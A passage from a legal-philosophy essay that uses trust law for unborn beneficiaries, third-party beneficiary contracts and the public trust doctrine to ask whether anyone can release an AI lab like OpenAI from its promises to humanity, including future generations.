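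Even a remote prospect of benefit can stop the rule from applying. In the High Court's *Susan Mary Harvey & Anor v Pamela Van Hoorn* (2023), the trustees could give money to any of a large group of relatives, including people born as late as 2069, but did not have to give anything to any of them. The judge accepted that someone who might receive money but has no right to it can block an agreement among the other beneficiaries.

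The obstacle remains as long as there might be another beneficiary. In the High Court's *Sally West & Anor v Elizabeth Ann Bullivant* (2026), trustees had paid out more than £3 million to the four daughters of a woman born in 1947. Any further child would have been entitled to a share, so the judge had to consider whether she might have one through fertility treatment or adoption. She had undergone a hysterectomy in 1984 and had never thought of adopting. The judge upheld the payments because it was "virtually certain" that she would have no other child, whereas nobody could be virtually certain that no more people will be born.

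English judges once had no general power to consent on behalf of people who could not. In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), a family wanted to rearrange its trusts to avoid a tax on death. The adults approved, and the change would have left more money for the children, born and unborn. The House of Lords refused, holding that a court's job is to carry out a trust, not to rewrite it merely because the new terms are better for people who cannot consent. The Lord Chancellor said any wider power would have to come from the legislature.

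Parliament provided one four years later. Under the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court may approve a change on behalf of "any person unborn", but only if the change would benefit that person. (The Act makes an exception for some interests under protective trusts.) *The Variation of Trusts* (2016), an overview by the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings, explains that the court consents only for those who cannot, so an adult who refuses can still stop the change. The court asks whether each person will benefit, and a gain to the group as a whole is not enough. It will accept a risk that a reasonable adult would take, though it will probably want insurance against that risk. The benefit need not be financial, and one court counted relief from a moral obligation that the beneficiary would have felt.

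A court can refuse approval. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), a family wanted to move its trusts to Jersey, where taxes were lower. The Court of Appeal refused because it did not think the move would benefit the children. Lord Denning said the court's function was "to protect those who cannot protect themselves".

American law relies more on private representatives. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that the Kansas Judicial Council reproduces with its official comments, a living person can consent for an unborn one if they have "a substantially identical interest" in the question and no conflict of interest. For example, if a trust divides its property equally among a couple's children, an adult daughter can usually consent for siblings not yet born, but not if she has a side arrangement with the trustee. Two people's interests may also match on one question and differ on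 another, so according to the comments, someone who could approve a trustee's accounts for another beneficiary might not be able to agree to end the trust for them.

If no suitable relative exists, a court can appoint a representative. The representative may consider the general benefit to living members of the family, which makes the American rule looser than the English one. The Kansas drafting committee proposed letting the trustee, as well as the court, choose the representative. That may be convenient in a family trust, but a lab using the same method would choose the person who could release it from its promise.

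### A worked example

The High Court's *Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020) shows how these rules work together. A family's trusts held shares in the family's companies. James, who was 55, had two adult daughters, Mollie and Lily. Under the existing terms, James would own one fund outright if he was still alive in about 2050, and his daughters would own a smaller one. Any further child born before Mollie turned 25, which was less than five months away, would share the smaller fund. To save tax and keep the shares in the family, the trustees proposed extending the trusts for 125 years. James and his children would have income for life but would no longer become outright owners.

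The living beneficiaries agreed, but they could not agree for anyone unborn. One of the trustees considered the proposal from the unborn beneficiaries' point of view, with advice from a separate barrister. The answer was easy for most of them, such as James's future grandchildren, because there would probably be more left for them if nobody in the older generations became an outright owner.

A further child of James was the difficult case, because this child would lose the chance to own part of the smaller fund. The judge had to assume that the child would be born, however unlikely that was. He found that the child would still gain overall, since James would give up his own right to the larger fund. He also noted that Mollie and Lily, who were in the position this child would be in, wanted to give up the same chance. Their choice was evidence that the terms were reasonable, but the court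 gave consent on the child's behalf.

A waiver for the unborn, on this model, has to meet three conditions:

1. Someone has authority to consent for them.
2. That person has no conflict of interest with them.
3. The change benefits each of the people for whom that person consents.

The conditions are separate. The court in *Chapman* lacked authority even though the family offered a benefit, while the court in *Weston* had authority but saw no benefit. The American rule expressly requires that there be no conflict of interest, and English courts also look for one. In the High Court's *John Michael Wythe & Ors v Andrea Zavos*, a court-appointed representative of unborn beneficiaries checked whether a conflict had tainted the trustees' decision.

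*Swan* also suggests how to represent people whose existence, like Mira's, depends on the decision. The judge considered "a future child of James", whoever that turned out to be, and compared what such a child would receive under the old and new terms. A representative for people born in 2090 could make the same comparison. This would give the representative a way to decide, though it would not settle whether a bad decision wrongs any of those people.

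### Applying the test to the present generation

Suppose OpenAI's commitment to stop competing applies in 2030, as in Mira's case, and everyone alive agrees to release OpenAI so that AGI arrives two years sooner. About 60 million people die each year, and earlier medical advances might save many of them. But suppose moving faster also adds one percentage point to the chance that a few governments use AI to hold power for centuries. People born in 2090 would have much the same medicines either way, so they would bear the extra risk and receive almost none of the benefit.

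It is hard to see where the living would get authority for this waiver. The 1958 Act applies to property held on trust, and a commitment to stop racing is not such property. Under the Uniform Trust Code, parents may represent an unborn child if they have no conflict of interest with the child, but parents in 2030 are not the parents of most people who will be alive in 2090. Agreement among all eight billion living people would not supply that authority, just as the agreement of every adult did not in *Chapman*.

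The living would also have a conflict of interest, even if they cared a great deal about their descendants. A seventy-year-old woman with heart disease has good reason to want new medicines in 2030 rather than 2032. A five-year-old girl has less at stake in those two years and more in what the world is like in 2090, so her interests are closer to those of people not yet born. The living may still represent the unborn well on other questions. For instance, they want a lab's safety tests to be honest, and later generations presumably will too.

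Later people would not benefit from a release in this example, but they might if the commitment itself had become dangerous. Suppose OpenAI would give one company control of nearly all advanced AI by helping its rival. Releasing OpenAI could then be better for people in 2090 than holding it to its promise, and a representative with authority and no conflict of interest would have good reason to agree. The risk would have to be one that a reasonable adult would accept, and no insurer could cover it.

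### Whether someone should be able to waive for them

A defender of waivers can argue that this test is too demanding for decisions on this scale. Every generation makes irreversible choices for its successors, and refusing to decide is also a choice. If nobody may release a lab on behalf of the unborn, a few people who wrote a charter in 2018 have fixed the terms for everyone, including anyone those terms turn out to harm. Later generations would inherit the benefits of AGI along with its risks, a kind of bargain Madison thought fair. Some of them might feel an obligation to people who would have died without an earlier cure, and an English court could count relief from that obligation as a benefit.

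Madison's answer works well against another argument the defender might draw from Jefferson's principle, that OpenAI's staff in 2060 will have to keep a promise other people made. Unlike the unborn, those staff will have chosen to join the company, and could have learned of its commitments first.

The need for someone to decide is a good reason to let somebody act, but it does not show that the act should end anyone's claim. Unlike a release, a justified breach would leave later people's claims intact. If the decision turns out well, people in 2090 will have little to complain about and can release the lab themselves. They need their claims most if it turns out badly. So a waiver that gives them nothing in return can hardly be for their benefit, even when the conduct it permits is for their benefit.

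An exchange is easier to defend. A representative might agree to end the stop-and-assist commitment if the lab accepted a stronger one, such as letting an independent body halt its training runs. Similarly, the possible child in *Swan* lost one right but gained from the other changes. Such an exchange could meet the third condition, but it would still need someone with the authority to agree to it, and nobody has that authority at present. The living therefore seem unable to waive the claims of the unborn by their own agreement, though they could perhaps create an independent office with the power to vary them.

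### Institutions that speak for later people

Several institutions already speak for future generations, but they can only advise or restrain, and none of those described here can give up a claim on future people's behalf.

Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how well a public body protects the ability of later people to meet their needs, and can make recommendations to it. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or decides on an alternative, so the commissioner cannot veto a decision. The commissioner's website overstates the office's power when it describes a duty to follow the recommendations. The commissioner also has no power to consent to a decision for the unborn.

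The law behind the commissioner's office may be strengthened. In March, the Welsh Government (2026) responded to 46 recommendations from the commissioner's 2025 report, the first of which was for a formal review of how the Act has worked. A cross-party committee of the Welsh parliament also called for a review in 2026. Business News Wales reports that the commissioner, Derek Walker, welcomed the committee's recognition that the Act needs strengthening.

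The United Nations has a statement of principle but no comparable office with powers of its own. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They pledged to take later generations' needs and interests into account, and noted a proposal for a special envoy to support this work. The declaration is not legally binding. The General Assembly plans to hold the first full review of progress in its session beginning in September 2028.

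Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone furthest in restraining the living. In March 2021 it considered a climate law that set targets for 2030 but gave too little detail about what would follow. The law let people use up so much of the country's remaining carbon budget by 2030 that the state might later have to restrict almost every kind of freedom to meet its climate obligations. The court held that this violated the rights of some of the people who brought the case, many of them young. Much like Jefferson, it objected to one generation consuming what the next would need.

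The court said that people who do not yet exist have no fundamental rights in the present, although the state has a constitutional duty to protect the natural conditions of life for future generations. The young claimants enforced their own rights, but the ruling also protects people born later, because the two groups' interests largely match on this question. Parliament responded within months by moving the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the law's yearly limits for individual sectors such as transport, and campaigners brought new complaints to the same court.

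## Contracts for the benefit of third parties, and when they can no longer be changed

If OpenAI's founders made their promise to the donors who paid for its early work, humanity is only the beneficiary, like Omar's mother. Contract lawyers have long argued about whether such a beneficiary has a right of her own, and when the two parties to the deal lose the power to take it away.

### Lawrence v Fox

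Under the traditional rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. *Lawrence v. Fox, 1859*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, recounts how the best-known American exception began with a debt in Buffalo. Holly lent Fox $300 and said that he himself owed Lawrence the same amount. Fox promised Holly that he would pay Lawrence the next day, but he never did. Lawrence sued Fox, and a jury awarded him $344.66, including interest.

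In *Lawrence v Fox*, heard by the New York Court of Appeals, Fox objected that he had made his promise to Holly, not to Lawrence. He added that Holly could have released him, so Lawrence had no control over the promise and could not sue on it. A will theorist would find this argument natural. Judge Gray rejected it, holding that Lawrence could sue because the promise was for his benefit and he had not released Fox. The court did not have to decide whether Holly could have released Fox, but Gray doubted it, because the law presumes that people accept promises made for their benefit until they show otherwise.

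Two of the judges who agreed with the result instead treated Holly as Lawrence's agent. On their view, Lawrence could become a promisee by ratifying what Holly had done when he heard about it. Donors could hardly act as humanity's agents in this way, because humanity has no means of ratifying anything.

Judge Comstock dissented. He thought Holly and Fox had "exclusive control" of the arrangement and could have cancelled it or chosen another creditor for Fox to pay. Hart took much the same view of the promise to look after the aged mother.

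### Intended and incidental beneficiaries

American courts now usually start from section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A beneficiary is an intended beneficiary, with a right to performance, if two conditions hold:

1. Recognising the right would help to carry out what the parties intended.
2. Either the promisor's performance would pay a debt that the promisee owes the beneficiary, or the circumstances show that the promisee means to give her the benefit.

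A third party who stands to gain from a contract but is not an intended beneficiary is an incidental beneficiary and has no right under it. In an example from RVCC's textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights*, an uncle contracts with a father to support the father's child. The child is an intended beneficiary and can sue the uncle, because the father has a legal duty to support the child. If Omar pays Ruth £20 to drive his mother to the hospital, his mother is also an intended beneficiary, but the hospital café that hopes to sell her lunch is an incidental one.

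The distinction between intended and incidental beneficiaries supplies a limit that critics say the interest theory lacks. In Sreenivasan's example of the £100, the sister would be an intended beneficiary and her child an incidental one. Humanity looks more like the sister, since a donor who pays a lab to benefit everyone presumably intends everyone to benefit. It is less clear that the donor also intends everyone to have a right to the benefit.

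### When the parties lose the power to change the deal

Even an intended beneficiary can lose her right if the parties change their minds early enough. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, compares releasing the promisor to taking back a gift. Once the beneficiary has a right of her own, nobody should extinguish it without her consent, so the question is when the right becomes hers, or "vests."

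The Illinois Supreme Court's *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) compares two answers. Four owners of a farm-equipment dealership had sold it for $350,000, payable in instalments. Dean Etheridge, one of the buyers, later sold half his shares to August Engelhaupt, who promised to take over half of Etheridge's debt to the sellers. Etheridge signed over his rights under that deal to a bank. In 1986 Engelhaupt instead paid the bank $83,385, and the bank agreed that this settled what he owed. The sellers sued Engelhaupt as beneficiaries of his promise.

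The lower courts ruled for the sellers, because since 1884 Illinois had treated a beneficiary's right as vesting as soon as the parties made their contract. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in favour of section 311 of the Restatement (Second), which most states that had considered the question already followed. Section 311 works as follows:

1. If the contract makes the beneficiary's right irrevocable, the parties cannot change it without her consent.
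2. If it does not, they can change or cancel the promise without asking her.
3. They lose this power once she materially changes her position in justifiable reliance on the promise, sues on it, or assents to it at the request of either party.
4. Her reliance, lawsuit or assent must come before she has notice of the change.

Suppose Omar hires Ruth on Monday to drive his mother on Friday. On Tuesday, Omar and Ruth can still agree to cancel. On Wednesday his mother, counting on the lift, gives up the last seat on the hospital minibus. After that, Omar can no longer release Ruth by himself. If he had told his mother the drive was off before she gave up the seat, she would have no claim on Ruth.

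The Illinois court adopted the new rule because it believed parties should be free to change their agreement if the change does not harm an outsider who gave nothing in return. It sent the case back so that the sellers could try to prove that they had relied on Engelhaupt's promise, sued in time or assented.

Humanity also gave nothing in return for a lab's promise, so it resembles the recipient of a gift. The first Restatement, published in 1932, protected gift recipients more strongly than creditors like the Illinois sellers, because gift recipients' rights vested immediately. Critics objected, and the second Restatement put both groups under the same rule. A founding agreement made for humanity's benefit would have been irrevocable from its first day under the 1932 rule, but not under the modern one.

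The modern rule also seems to better describe what people owe one another. If Omar and Ruth cancel before Omar's mother has heard of the plan, they do not seem to have wronged her. But once she has given up her seat, Ruth cannot fairly tell her that the arrangement was only with Omar.

### The British rule

England kept the privity rule until the UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract says she can, or if the term purports to benefit her and the parties did not intend to deny her that right. The contract must identify her by name, as a member of a class, or by a description, but she need not exist when the contract is made. "Every person alive in 2090" would apparently qualify as a class.

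The Act and section 311 differ about what makes the right vest:

| | Immediate vesting | Section 311 | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent | Not needed | Counts if either party requested it | Counts once the beneficiary communicates it to the promisor |
| Reliance | Not needed | Counts if it is material and justifiable | Counts if the promisor knows of it or should have foreseen it |
| Lawsuit | Not needed | Counts | Not a separate ground |

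If a million people wrote to a lab to accept its promise to humanity, their letters could prevent the lab and its donors from changing those people's rights without their consent under the British rule. Under section 311, the letters would have this effect only if the lab or its donors had asked for them.

The Act lets a contract name people who do not yet exist as beneficiaries. But they cannot write letters or rely on promises, so the parties can ordinarily remove their rights before they are born. Ruth's letter to her future child was much the same kind of standing offer.

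The parties can also include a term that lets them change the contract without the beneficiary's consent, and company charters often reserve a similar power. The Lord Chancellor's Department's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* add that the consent rule covers changes made by a new agreement. If a construction contract already allows one party to alter the work, that party can still do so without the beneficiary's consent. A lab could likewise revise its mission without that consent if its founding agreement allowed it to.

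Unlike section 311, the Act lets courts dispense with the beneficiary's consent. The parties can ask a court to do this if nobody can reasonably find her, or if she is mentally incapable of consenting. They can also ask if the promisor should have foreseen that she would rely on the promise, but nobody can reasonably find out whether she did. The court can set conditions, including compensation.

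The last of these grounds fits humanity well. Nobody could find out which of eight billion people had changed their plans because of a lab's promise, so a court might release the lab from whatever it owed them and require something in return. But this ground does not cover people who have told the lab that they accept its promise, or whose reliance the lab already knows about. The Act also gives outsiders no rights under a company's constitution, so humanity could not use the Act to enforce a promise that a British lab made there.

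### Why courts resist claims by the public

Courts are much more reluctant to find a right when the beneficiary is the public. Under section 313 of the Restatement (Second), if a company contracts with a government to serve the public and fails to perform, a member of the public usually cannot claim contract damages for the resulting losses. The exceptions are contracts that provide for this liability, and some cases in which the government itself would be liable to that person.

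The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co* (1928). A water company had contracted with Rensselaer to supply water to the city's fire hydrants for $42.50 a year each. A fire spread from a building to a nearby warehouse and destroyed it. The warehouse's owner said the company had known of the fire and failed to supply enough water to stop it.

Chief Judge Cardozo held that the warehouse owner had no claim. The city's residents benefited from the hydrants, but the company had taken on a duty only to the city. If it also owed a duty to each resident, it might have to pay for the loss of an entire city, a "crushing burden" that Cardozo thought no company would accept for so small a fee. He compared the owner to a visitor who catches a cold because a supplier failed to deliver fuel to a public building. Most American courts took the same view, including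 the U.S. Supreme Court, which had rejected a taxpayer's claim against another water company in 1912.

Cardozo accepted that members of the public can sometimes sue. Courts had allowed claims where a company had agreed with a city on what it would charge households for water or passengers for tram rides. In those cases the company owed each customer something definite, and it must have expected to be liable to anyone it overcharged.

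Even a small group of beneficiaries can claim large damages. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc.*, the plaintiffs said they belonged to a class of at most 2,017 disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. The government had paid three companies to create jobs for people like them, and the companies had provided far fewer than they promised. The plaintiffs sought about $3.6 million from Socoma, which had received $712,500. California's Supreme Court decided that the plaintiffs were only incidental beneficiaries.

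The U.S. Supreme Court case *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011) concerned standard agreements that drug manufacturers had signed with the federal health department. The agreements capped the prices the manufacturers could charge certain clinics and hospitals. An official report estimated that these providers had overpaid by $3.9 million in a single month. Santa Clara County, which ran several of them, sued the manufacturers as a beneficiary of the agreements.

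The county lost, even though the agreements named the providers as the recipients of the discounts. The agreements merely repeated duties that Congress had already imposed by statute and left to the department to enforce. The court feared that thousands of separate lawsuits would produce conflicting rulings. It also quoted a treatise that separates intending to benefit someone from intending to let that person enforce the benefit, a distinction that matters especially when the promisee is a government.

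### Whether the reasons apply to a moral claim

The fear of unlimited liability is mainly a fear of damages. The water company's bill would have grown with every building that burned down, but some moral duties are no harder to fulfil when more people hold the claim. If OpenAI had to stop competing with a rival, it would give up its lead only once, whether it owed this to one person or to eight billion. It could also easily apologise to everyone. The objection is stronger against a promise to share the wealth from AGI, because each additional claimant would add to the cost.

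Cardozo also argued that we should hesitate to read a promise in a way that would ruin the promisor, unless the promisor clearly meant it, and this point does apply to AI labs. No lab has promised to compensate everyone on Earth if AGI goes badly, and it would be strange to infer such a promise from a mission statement. But OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, while the water company had never described its duty as one to the city's residents. That makes it harder for OpenAI to say it meant to owe humanity nothing.

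The worry about conflicting lawsuits in *Astra* concerns who should enforce a duty. On Sreenivasan's account of surrogates, people can hold a claim that only an official can enforce, so limiting lawsuits does not by itself show that the public has no claim. The distinction between benefiting people and giving them a right is more damaging to the case for a public claim, because a contract could be made entirely for humanity's benefit and still give humanity no claim under it.

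Part of Cardozo's reasoning even helps the public. He described the failure to supply water as at most the denial of a benefit, and distinguished it from launching "a force or instrument of harm". He also left open what would follow from reckless indifference. A lab that fails to share a new medicine resembles the water company, but one that releases a dangerous system is more like the person who started the fire, and it would have duties to the people it endangered even without a contract.

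### A founding agreement "for humanity"

OpenAI launched in 2015, and its co-founder Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A federal judge found that no single document was a contract and that Musk's emails with the defendants did not form an express one, but she let him argue that their conduct had created one, according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a promise, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

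Suppose a lab's founders had made a clearer agreement by signing a contract on its behalf with ten donors in December 2015. The donors agreed to give $50 million, and the lab agreed to develop AGI for the benefit of all humanity and to stop competing if a careful rival came close to building it first. The lab is the promisor, the donors are the promisees and humanity is the beneficiary. Assume also that a court would accept humanity as an intended beneficiary, despite cases like *Moch*.

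A week later, everyone who signed has second thoughts. The founders cannot cancel the contract alone, but they can if the donors agree. Nobody outside the room has heard of the promise, so nobody has assented to or relied on it. Section 311 and the British Act would both allow the cancellation, although charity law might still restrict what the lab could do with any money it had already received.

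By 2025, the lab has advertised its promise for years, and Priya, a researcher, has turned down a job at twice the salary because she believed it. The lab and its donors can no longer remove her right without her consent, because she is part of humanity, she has given up something substantial, and the lab could easily have foreseen that she would. Someone who joined after the lab had openly dropped the commitment could not claim this protection.

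Priya's reliance does not obviously prevent the parties from changing anyone else's right. A farmer in Peru who has never heard of the lab has not changed his plans because of it, and neither have most other people. Under the British Act, the parties need a beneficiary's consent only to change that beneficiary's own entitlement. This fits the distributive reading, on which each person's right would vest separately.

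If the lab stopped racing because of its promise to Priya, the farmer would still gain, but his protection would depend on her. Suppose 2,000 people have relied on the promise and the lab pays each of them $1 million to release the lab from it. For $2 billion, the lab and its donors would regain the power to cancel a commitment meant to protect eight billion people.

On the collective reading, reliance by some members might instead make the whole group's right unchangeable, and then Priya could not sell it. Neither section 311 nor the British Act settles this, because both deal with beneficiaries one at a time. The collective reading is attractive for a duty that the lab can only keep or break for everyone, but the lab would then need the consent of a group that cannot give it.

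Cancelling the founding agreement would also leave any later promises in place. OpenAI published its Charter more than two years after it launched. If the Charter is a promise to humanity, the donors were not its promisees, so they could not have released OpenAI from it, even on the day it was published.

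## The public trust doctrine and duties a government cannot give away

The parties to a contract can usually cancel it before any beneficiary relies on it, but American courts hold governments to a stricter rule for some public property. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds its navigable waters and the land beneath them as trustee for the people, and no legislature can permanently give up control of them. If a lab owed humanity a duty of this kind, its board could not end it by agreement with donors, shareholders or anyone else.

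### The Chicago harbour

In April 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, reaching a mile out from the company's tracks on the Chicago waterfront. The bill had started as a plan to let the city enlarge its harbour, but legislators changed the recipient before passing it. The railroad could not sell the land or obstruct shipping, but it could lease the land for as long as it liked and decide where and when to build docks. A later legislature repealed the grant in 1873. The railroad still claimed the land, so in 1883 the attorney general sued it in the name of the people of Illinois.

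The U.S. Supreme Court sided 4–3 with the state in *Illinois Central Railroad Company v. Illinois* (1892). Justice Stephen Field accepted that Illinois owned the lake bed, but not in the way it owned land it meant to sell. The state held the lake bed in trust so that people could sail, trade and fish there without private interference. It could carry out that trust only by keeping control, and the grant would have given a company control of nearly the whole harbour. Any such grant was therefore revocable, if it was not void from the start. Field thought the state might have to pay for improvements made under such a grant, but could take back control whenever it judged best.

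A state that sells land normally gives the buyer what Hohfeld called an immunity, since the next legislature cannot simply cancel the sale. Justice Field held that the 1869 legislature had no power to give the railroad such an immunity over the harbour. A legislature could not "give away nor sell the discretion of its successors", because a harbour may need different laws at different times. His argument resembles Jefferson's about debts and constitutions but is much narrower, since it does not affect ordinary sales and contracts.

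Field compared the trust to a state's police power, its general authority to keep order and protect the public. A state can lend this power to a city for a time but can always take it back. Twelve years earlier, the Supreme Court had let Mississippi ban lotteries even though the state had sold a company the right to run one for 25 years.

The rule still lets a state grant a parcel of the lake bed if the transfer improves the public's use of the water, as a pier can, or leaves the public's interest in the rest substantially unimpaired. Justice George Shiras, dissenting, could not see how a legislature's power could depend on the size of a parcel, and thought legislators should judge the effect on the public themselves. Field admitted that he knew of no earlier case of a court striking down such a grant. The boundary between a parcel and a harbour is vague, but it can still rule out clear cases,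 and a grant of 1,000 acres covering the whole outer harbour of Chicago seems to be one.

### Mono Lake and the duty to keep watch

In a 1970 article, the law professor Joseph Sax argued that courts could use the doctrine much more widely, to protect natural resources that public agencies were neglecting. According to Mono Basin Research's *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a Berkeley student influenced by the article was the first to suggest using the doctrine in court to save Mono Lake, a salt lake in eastern California.

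In 1940 the state's water authority let Los Angeles take almost all the water from four of the five streams that feed the lake. Officials regretted the likely damage but believed they had no choice, because the law ranked household use above all other uses. By 1979 the lake had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60, and its surface had dropped 43 feet, so coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested.

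The California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) added a duty of continuing supervision to Field's ban on giving trust property away. The court's conclusions were these:

1. The state may let a city take water even if this harms the lake, because much of California depends on water from distant streams.
2. Before it does so, it must consider the harm, and must avoid or reduce it where feasible.
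3. Afterwards it must keep supervising the use of the water, and it may reconsider its decision as knowledge and needs change.
4. Nobody can acquire a permanent right to take water in a way that harms the trust.

The judges objected that "no responsible body" had ever weighed Los Angeles's need for water against the lake's. They allowed the water board or a court to do so, without deciding themselves how much water the city could have. In 1994 the board cut the city's share so that the lake could partly refill.

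A trustee can also fail in its duty without transferring anything. *Court Finds North Carolina Fisheries Managers Violated the Public Trust* (Witek, 2026) describes a ruling of 17 August 2026 in which a state trial judge held North Carolina liable for the decline of its coastal fish. Commercial catches of finfish rose from 40 million pounds in 1972 to more than 90 million in 1981, then collapsed, and are now half what they were in the early 1970s. The judge relied on both the public trust doctrine and the state constitution. According to *Court rules North Carolina violated legal duty to protect coastal fisheries*, the winning side's account from the Coastal Conservation Association, none of the 13 coastal fish stocks the state manages is currently viable. The court has not yet decided what the state must do.

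### Who the beneficiaries are

The beneficiaries of the trust Field described were the people of Illinois. He thought everyone would see a transfer of the harbour to a foreign country as a "gross perversion of the trust". So the doctrine protects a political community with its own government, and humanity is not such a community. Later generations of Illinoisans benefit from Field's rule indirectly, because it leaves the power to protect the harbour with whoever governs the state in their time. North Carolina's courts are more explicit about later generations, and describe a duty to keep fisheries safe "for all time".

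Two well-known rulings explicitly include later generations, although both rest mainly on environmental rights in a constitution. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children asked the Philippine government to cancel its logging licences, arguing that the country would otherwise run out of forest within ten years. According to the Asian Development Bank's summary, the Supreme Court held that the children could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. The court revived the case, which a lower court had dismissed, but did not itself cancel any licences. The ruling let the children defend later generations' interests, which is a much narrower power than being able to give those interests up.

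The other ruling is the Montana Supreme Court's *Held v. State of Montana* (2024). Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". Sixteen young people, aged 2 to 18 when they sued, challenged a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. The court struck the law down by six votes to one. The trial judge had already refused to order a plan for cutting emissions, and nobody appealed that refusal. The Montana Supreme Court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024) adds that whether a particular project needs a greenhouse gas analysis is a question for later cases.

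The dissenting judge in *Held* thought the young people had no standing, the legal entitlement to bring a case, because their injury was no different from everybody else's. The majority answered that if shared injuries did not count, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". This answer also helps someone defending humanity's claim against a lab, because it means that a claim does not disappear when eight billion people share it.

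Federal courts have been less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people argued that the federal government is a trustee of the environment. An appeals court threw the case out in 2020 and directed them to the political branches of government, according to the ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends with Supreme Court's cert denial*. On 24 March 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear their final appeal. The Justice Department (2025) stressed in a statement on the case's end that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The questions before the Supreme Court, listed in SCOTUSblog's *Juliana v. United States*, concerned standing and court procedure, so its refusal left open whether the federal government is a trustee of the environment.

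People may hold a right that a court recognises but be unable to enforce it. In June 2026 the Texas Supreme Court blocked a challenge to beach closures for the rocket company SpaceX. *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures* (Langford and Lindell, 2026) reports the court's view that the state constitution preserves public access to beaches but does not let private groups sue to enforce it. On Sreenivasan's account of surrogates, the public could still hold the right.

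### Whether a lab could be a trustee

The doctrine and a lab's promise have different structures.

| | Public trust | A lab's promise to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee or promisor | A state | A private company |
| Beneficiaries | The people of that state | All of humanity |
| Thing held | Navigable waters and the land beneath them | Models, computers and data that the company controls |
| Source of the duty | The state's position as sovereign | The company's own statements |
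| Permitted | Choosing between trust uses; granting parcels and revocable rights | Choosing how to carry out the mission |
| Forbidden | Giving up control for good | Abandoning the mission, if the promise binds |

The most serious difference is where the duty comes from. Illinois could not give the harbour away because it had never owned it as a private landowner would. California's courts have let the state enforce the trust against people who bought tidal land from it long ago, without compensating them for the limits on its use, because the land was already subject to the trust when they bought it. OpenAI built its models with investors' and donors' money, and the public never owned them. The chips a lab buys from a manufacturer carry no such trust, so a court that declared the lab's models to be trust property would be imposing a new burden on the company.

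A model is also unlike a lake bed because other companies can build their own models. Chicago had only one harbour, and whoever controlled it could decide what everyone else built there. If a single lab came to control nearly all advanced AI, people might depend on it in a similar way. But that dependence would mainly be a reason for a government to regulate the lab, and would not make the lab the trustee.

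The doctrine fits better where the public already has a stake in what a lab uses. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed that American states and cities hold their residents' personal data in public trust. A government could then let companies use the data, but only in ways that benefited the public broadly and not just a few firms. The government would be the trustee, as in Illinois, and the data would be held in trust as the lake bed was.

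If a country gave one lab exclusive and permanent control of all its citizens' health records, a later government could, by Field's reasoning, take that control back. A two-year licence to use some of the records for cancer research would be more like the grant of a single parcel of lake bed, because it would leave the public's interest in the other records intact. But revoking the larger grant might achieve less than it did in Chicago, because Illinois got the whole lake bed back, while a lab that returned the records might keep a model it had trained on them.

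Field's comparison with the police power may matter more for AI than his account of the lake bed. If a state promised a lab that it would never regulate the lab's models in return for a new data centre, a later legislature would have a strong argument that the promise did not bind it, because the state had tried to sell an authority that it holds to protect the public.

Field's reason for saying that one legislature cannot bind the next does not apply to OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment, though a lab might argue that the company's leaders in 2018 likewise could not bind its board in 2030 to stop competing with a rival. Field limited the legislature's discretion to protect the public from losing control of its harbour, whereas the commitment is meant to protect the public by restricting the company. Companies also routinely make long-term contracts that bind later boards.

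### How much an inalienable duty requires

Critics of the doctrine doubt that courts should expand it. Richard Lazarus, an environmental lawyer, argued in the 1980s that modern statutes and regulators had made it largely unnecessary. James Huffman, a legal scholar, argues that courts have misread its history, and that judges who extend it take decisions from elected legislatures and rights from property owners. Montana's governor made a similar complaint about *Held*, although that ruling applied the state's written constitution. In a statement from his office, *Gov. Gianforte Statement on Held v. Montana Ruling* (2024), he accused the court of infringing on the legislature's right to make policy.

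Lazarus's objection is weaker for AI than for water, because governments have regulated water for much longer. Huffman's is harder to answer, because a judge who held a lab to a public trust would have to decide what benefits humanity without a statute that defines this, and there is no electorate of all humanity to correct a mistake.

The doctrine's defenders can reply that it leaves most decisions to the trustee. Los Angeles went on taking water from the Mono Basin, and the board that cut its share could have chosen a larger or smaller cut. This discretion makes the doctrine less threatening, but also less useful to anyone who hopes an inalienable duty will guarantee a particular result. Even if nobody could release a lab from its duty to humanity, the lab might still decide for itself whether an early or a late launch would benefit humanity more.

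This discretion has some limit. In the Mono Lake case, California's attorney general sought as much freedom for the state as possible, arguing that the trust should protect any public use of the water. The court rejected this argument because the trust would then have restricted nothing. It held that the state could not free tidal land from the trust just because granting it would raise tax revenue. OpenAI's mission is open to the same abuse if every product that helps somebody counts as benefiting humanity.

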